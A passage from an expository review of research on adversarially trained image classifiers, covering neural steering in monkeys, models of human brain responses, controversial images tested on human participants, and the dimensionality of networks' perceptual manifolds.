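| 3 | 27–164 | 152 | 3.5 |

On average, responses at sites 1 and 2 rose above their normal maximum, and responses at site 3 came close to its own. Across a wider set of goals, the intended change was about two and a half times as large as the unintended change. The network predicted an even better result, so it was an imperfect model of the monkeys' neurons. Errors in the fitting may explain some of that gap. These errors alone reduced precision about fivefold when the researchers replaced the monkey with simulated neurons taken from the network itself.

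The researchers could barely see the alterations, but they didn't run a visibility test. They suggest that many patterns of IT activity may correspond to much the same perception. If so, an attacker could change the neurons' activity a great deal without changing what the monkey sees.

These experiments show what an adversarially trained network can do, but not that it does better than a standard one. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Prince and colleagues from the same year that achieved stronger control of neurons with adversarially trained networks than with standard ones.

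### Models of human brain responses

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, compared standard and adversarially trained networks as models of the human brain. They used existing brain scans of four people who had all viewed the same 1,000 photographs. The scans covered three brain areas, one that responds most strongly to faces, one to bodies and one to scenes. They tested 14 standard networks and several adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, fitting a linear formula for each that predicted the brain response from the network's features.

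The networks predicted the responses about equally well, but their predictions differed greatly in stability. McNeal and Ratan Murty altered photographs within an L2 budget of 5, or about three brightness levels per pixel value if spread evenly. This was below the threshold for noticing noise in a pilot test. With standard networks, these changes could move a high predicted response to a face far outside the normal range. The predictions of adversarially trained networks changed much less.

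Perturbations made for one standard network also had little effect on the predictions of others. Those made for adversarially trained networks transferred better, and when the researchers allowed larger changes, the pictures changed in ways people could recognise. The program made objects look more like faces to raise the predicted response of the face area, and turned people into background to raise that of the scene area.

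McNeal and Ratan Murty treat this stability as a sign that adversarially trained networks are closer to the brain. This assumes that brain responses hardly change when people can't see that a picture has been altered. The monkey experiments cast doubt on that assumption, because nearly imperceptible alterations drove some neurons beyond their normal range. Both results could be correct, since a brain scan averages over many neurons and may hide large changes in a few. Settling this would require scanning people while they view the altered pictures, which McNeal and Ratan Murty propose as future work.

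### Images on which robust classifiers disagree

Reznik and colleagues tested more directly whether robust classifiers put pictures in the same categories as people. Ordinary photographs are a weak test of this. If two classifiers each agree with people on 95 of 100 photographs, the two can differ on at most ten, but they may rely on very different features that occur together in ordinary photographs.

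A controversial image is made so that two classifiers confidently disagree about it. Anyone who picks between the two labels must disagree with at least one classifier, so every image provides evidence about which classifier judges images more like people do. The test is severe because a program searches for each classifier's mistakes.

Reznik and colleagues used four ImageNet classifiers, all adversarially trained with an L∞ budget of 4/255. They made the images as follows.

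1. Choose two classifiers, $f$ and $g$, and give each a different target class, such as "lion" for $f$ and "race car" for $g$.
2. Generate candidate pictures with BigGAN, an image generator that turns a list of numbers into a picture. This keeps the results looking like objects instead of static.
3. Score each candidate $x$ with the loss below. Use an evolution strategy to move the search towards the lowest scores, for up to 500 rounds.
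4. Repeat the search from eight starting points and keep the three pictures on which both classifiers are most confident.

$$L(x) = -\log f(\text{lion} \mid x) - \log g(\text{race car} \mid x) .$$

If both probabilities are 0.9, the loss is about 0.21. If one is 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is about 4.6, so the search can't succeed by raising only one probability. The researchers obtained three images for each combination of six classifier pairs and 56 ordered class pairs, or 1,008 images in total.

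Sixty people each judged 168 of the images with no time limit, and each image received ten answers. They chose between the two target classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The researchers compared each answer with the classifier's choice and with the majority answer of the other nine people who saw the image.

| Images and answers | Classifiers' agreement with people | Agreement of other people's majority |
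|---|---|---|
| Images made using the classifier itself | 48.6–51.3% | 85.0–86.8% |
| The same images, "certain" answers only | 48.0–52.6% | 92.6–93.5% |

The classifiers did no better on images where all ten people gave the same answer, so uncertainty among the participants can't explain the result. When the researchers took confidence into account, the two convolutional classifiers showed a weak relationship with people's answers, while the other two did not differ significantly from chance.

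Every answer agrees with exactly one of the two classifiers that produced the image, so the average over all four has to be about 50%, whatever people answer. The result is still informative because no classifier did clearly better than the others. When the researchers simulated people whose answers followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored 85.5–87.9%, and the other three would have averaged about 38%.

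So none of the four matches people. But the search would find mistakes even if they were rare, so a score near 50% doesn't measure how often a classifier disagrees with people.

A fairer estimate of the gap comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while pairs of participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, a difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). Guessing would produce 50% agreement, so these classifiers were a little over halfway from chance to the level of agreement between two people. The researchers had selected these images because robust classifiers confidently disagreed about them, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs.

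Among the 17 classifiers, the more robust ones did not agree significantly better with people. This is weak evidence that robustness and agreement are unrelated, because with so few classifiers only a correlation of about 0.48 or more would have been significant. People also had to choose one of two labels, so some answers may reflect only a resemblance, as in the studies of fooling images. The high agreement on "certain" answers makes this less of a concern.

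Despite this result, adversarial training may still affect how humanlike a network is. Reznik and colleagues report that Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) made controversial images from digits and CIFAR-10 classes. When a robust network and an ordinary one classified an image differently, people's judgments tended to match the robust network's.

### How many images a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues study the mismatch using geometry. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images it assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample the manifold, they start from random noise, follow the gradient that raises the class's probability, and stop when the probability passes 0.9. They then use two measures to estimate how many dimensions the samples spread over.

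The participation ratio uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of the samples' covariance matrix, which are the amounts of variation in independent directions:

$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2} .$$

Ten equal eigenvalues give a dimension of 10. If one eigenvalue is 10 and the other nine are 1, the dimension is $19^2/109$, or about 3.3, because most of the variation lies in one direction.

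The other measure uses the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The median ratio $r_2/r_1$ is $2^{1/2} \approx 1.41$ in two dimensions and $2^{1/20} \approx 1.035$ in 20 dimensions. In high dimensions, the method needs an enormous number of samples and underestimates the dimension, so the values for networks are lower bounds.

| Pictures and network | Participation ratio: natural images | Participation ratio: network's set | Nearest neighbours: natural images | Nearest neighbours: network's set |
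|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary network | about 10 | about 3,060 | about 20 | at least 500 |
| CIFAR-10, most robust networks | about 10 | about 250 | about 24 | at least about 150 |
| 224×224 pictures, CLIP | about 20 | over 135,000 | about 45 | at least 3,450 |

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the ordinary network's set, with 3,060 dimensions by the participation ratio, fills almost the whole space. Salvatore and colleagues summarise the contrast as 3,060 dimensions against about 20, but these figures come from different measures. The participation ratio gives 3,060 against 10, and the other measure gives at least 500 against 20, so the gap is very large either way. If each dimension had two possible values, 20 dimensions would allow about a million combinations, while the number of combinations for 3,060 dimensions would have 922 digits.

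The CLIP results need careful interpretation because the measured set contains images that score far above ordinary matching photographs. The researchers accepted an image only if its similarity to a caption was at least 0.6, but photographs that fit a simple caption usually score about 0.3, and random noise scores about 0.25. A meaningless string of letters also produced a set with about the same number of dimensions as real captions did.

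### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why a large set should make a network easier to attack. They replace the set with a filled $d$-dimensional ellipsoid in $D$-dimensional space. The ellipsoid's centre and the image under attack are random points in a unit cube.

1. Along any axis, a random point has a variance of 1/12. The difference between two independent points has twice that, or 1/6.
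2. The ellipsoid has no extent in $D-d$ directions, so nothing reduces the gap there. These directions contribute $(D-d)/6$ to the expected squared distance.
3. In the other $d$ directions, the image lies about $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre. The ellipsoid reaches outwards by roughly its average radius $R$ (a root mean square), so only the excess counts.

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{distance}^2] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\!\left(0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right)^2 .$$

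For $D = 3{,}072$, the first term is about 509 when $d = 20$ and only 2 when $d = 3{,}060$. In the researchers' simulations, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions to about 50 for those that filled every dimension. For comparison, two random points have an expected squared distance of 512.

The simplified model predicts the right trend but doesn't explain attacks at the standard budget. A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, while changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 length of only 1.74. Real sets are not ellipsoids with random centres, and an attacker only has to make some wrong class more probable than the correct one, which is easier than reaching a probability of 0.9.

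### What the correlation leaves unproved

The theory predicts that more robust networks should have sets with fewer dimensions, and that random points should lie further from those sets. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for the ordinary network to about 250 for the most robust ones, while the squared distance from random noise rose from near zero to about 600. Similar trends appeared on ImageNet, and distances from natural images were only slightly smaller than those from noise.

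Some samples from the most robust networks became recognisable. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, samples for horse, dog and deer looked like those animals, and these classes had unusually low participation ratios of 80 to 140. In most other cases, people would see only noise.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that networks cannot become fully robust unless their sets shrink to a human-like number of dimensions. The correlation between robustness and lower dimension doesn't prove this, because adversarial training could cause both without either causing the other. A direct test would reduce the dimension by some other means and check whether robustness improves.

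The sampling method may also create some of the correlation. Each search starts from random noise, which varies in every direction. If a network is easy to attack, a tiny change is enough to reach the threshold, so the samples still look like the starting noise and have a high participation ratio. A robust network requires larger changes, so the samples have more chance to become alike. The measured dimension may therefore partly reflect how easy the network is to attack.

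The fixed threshold raises a similar problem. Robust networks usually give the correct class a probability of only 60–70% on test pictures they label correctly, whereas ordinary networks often exceed 95%. A threshold of 0.9 therefore selects unusually confident cases for a robust network but routine ones for an ordinary network. The human figure is also probably too low, because it is based on natural photographs, and people would also recognise a cat in a sketch or an oddly coloured photograph.

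Robustness and high dimension can coexist. One of the 18 networks had 43.21% robust accuracy and participation ratios ranging from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. For the most robust networks, the average distance from random noise to a class's set was about 24, yet even these networks gave wrong answers on more than a quarter of test pictures after changes no longer than 1.74. The average distance to a class is therefore a poor guide to the distance to the nearest error.

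### How both findings can hold

A network can help predict or steer brain activity and still classify images differently from people. Adversarial training constrains a network's outputs only near its training images. Steering experiments also start from natural photographs and make limited changes, so they mostly test whether the network and the brain respond alike to images close to those photographs. Controversial images can differ from natural photographs much more.

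For example, suppose a picture has two features, $a$ and $b$. People call it a dog when $a + b$ is positive, and a network does so when $a + b - 0.1\,b^3$ is positive. In ordinary photographs, $b$ is close to zero. At $a=1$, $b=0$, both scores are 1, and a small change to either feature has almost the same effect on both scores, so someone could use the network to work out how to influence people near this point. At $a=1$, $b=4$, the human score is 5 and the network's is −1.4, so people call the picture a dog and the network does not.

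Brain studies also use the network differently than classification does. Gaziv and colleagues fitted a new formula to thousands of neural responses, using features from inside the network as inputs. A network may contain features that help predict brain responses but combine them differently than humans do when it assigns a label. Accurate prediction of neural responses therefore can't replace a test of the labels.

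In such a test, the evaluator should make controversial images with the model being tested, because images made with other classifiers can miss its particular mistakes. Reznik and colleagues' four classifiers agreed with people on 64.6–72.0% of answers about images made using other pairs, but on only about half when they were part of the pair used to make the images.

Reznik and colleagues suggest generative classifiers as a possible remedy. An ordinary classifier learns only which label fits a picture, while a generative classifier learns what pictures of each class look like and picks the class that best accounts for a given picture. This provides some guidance for classifying pictures far from the training examples. On digits and CIFAR-10, generative and partly generative classifiers predicted people's answers to controversial images better than ordinary classifiers did. It is still unknown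 whether this also holds for ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes.
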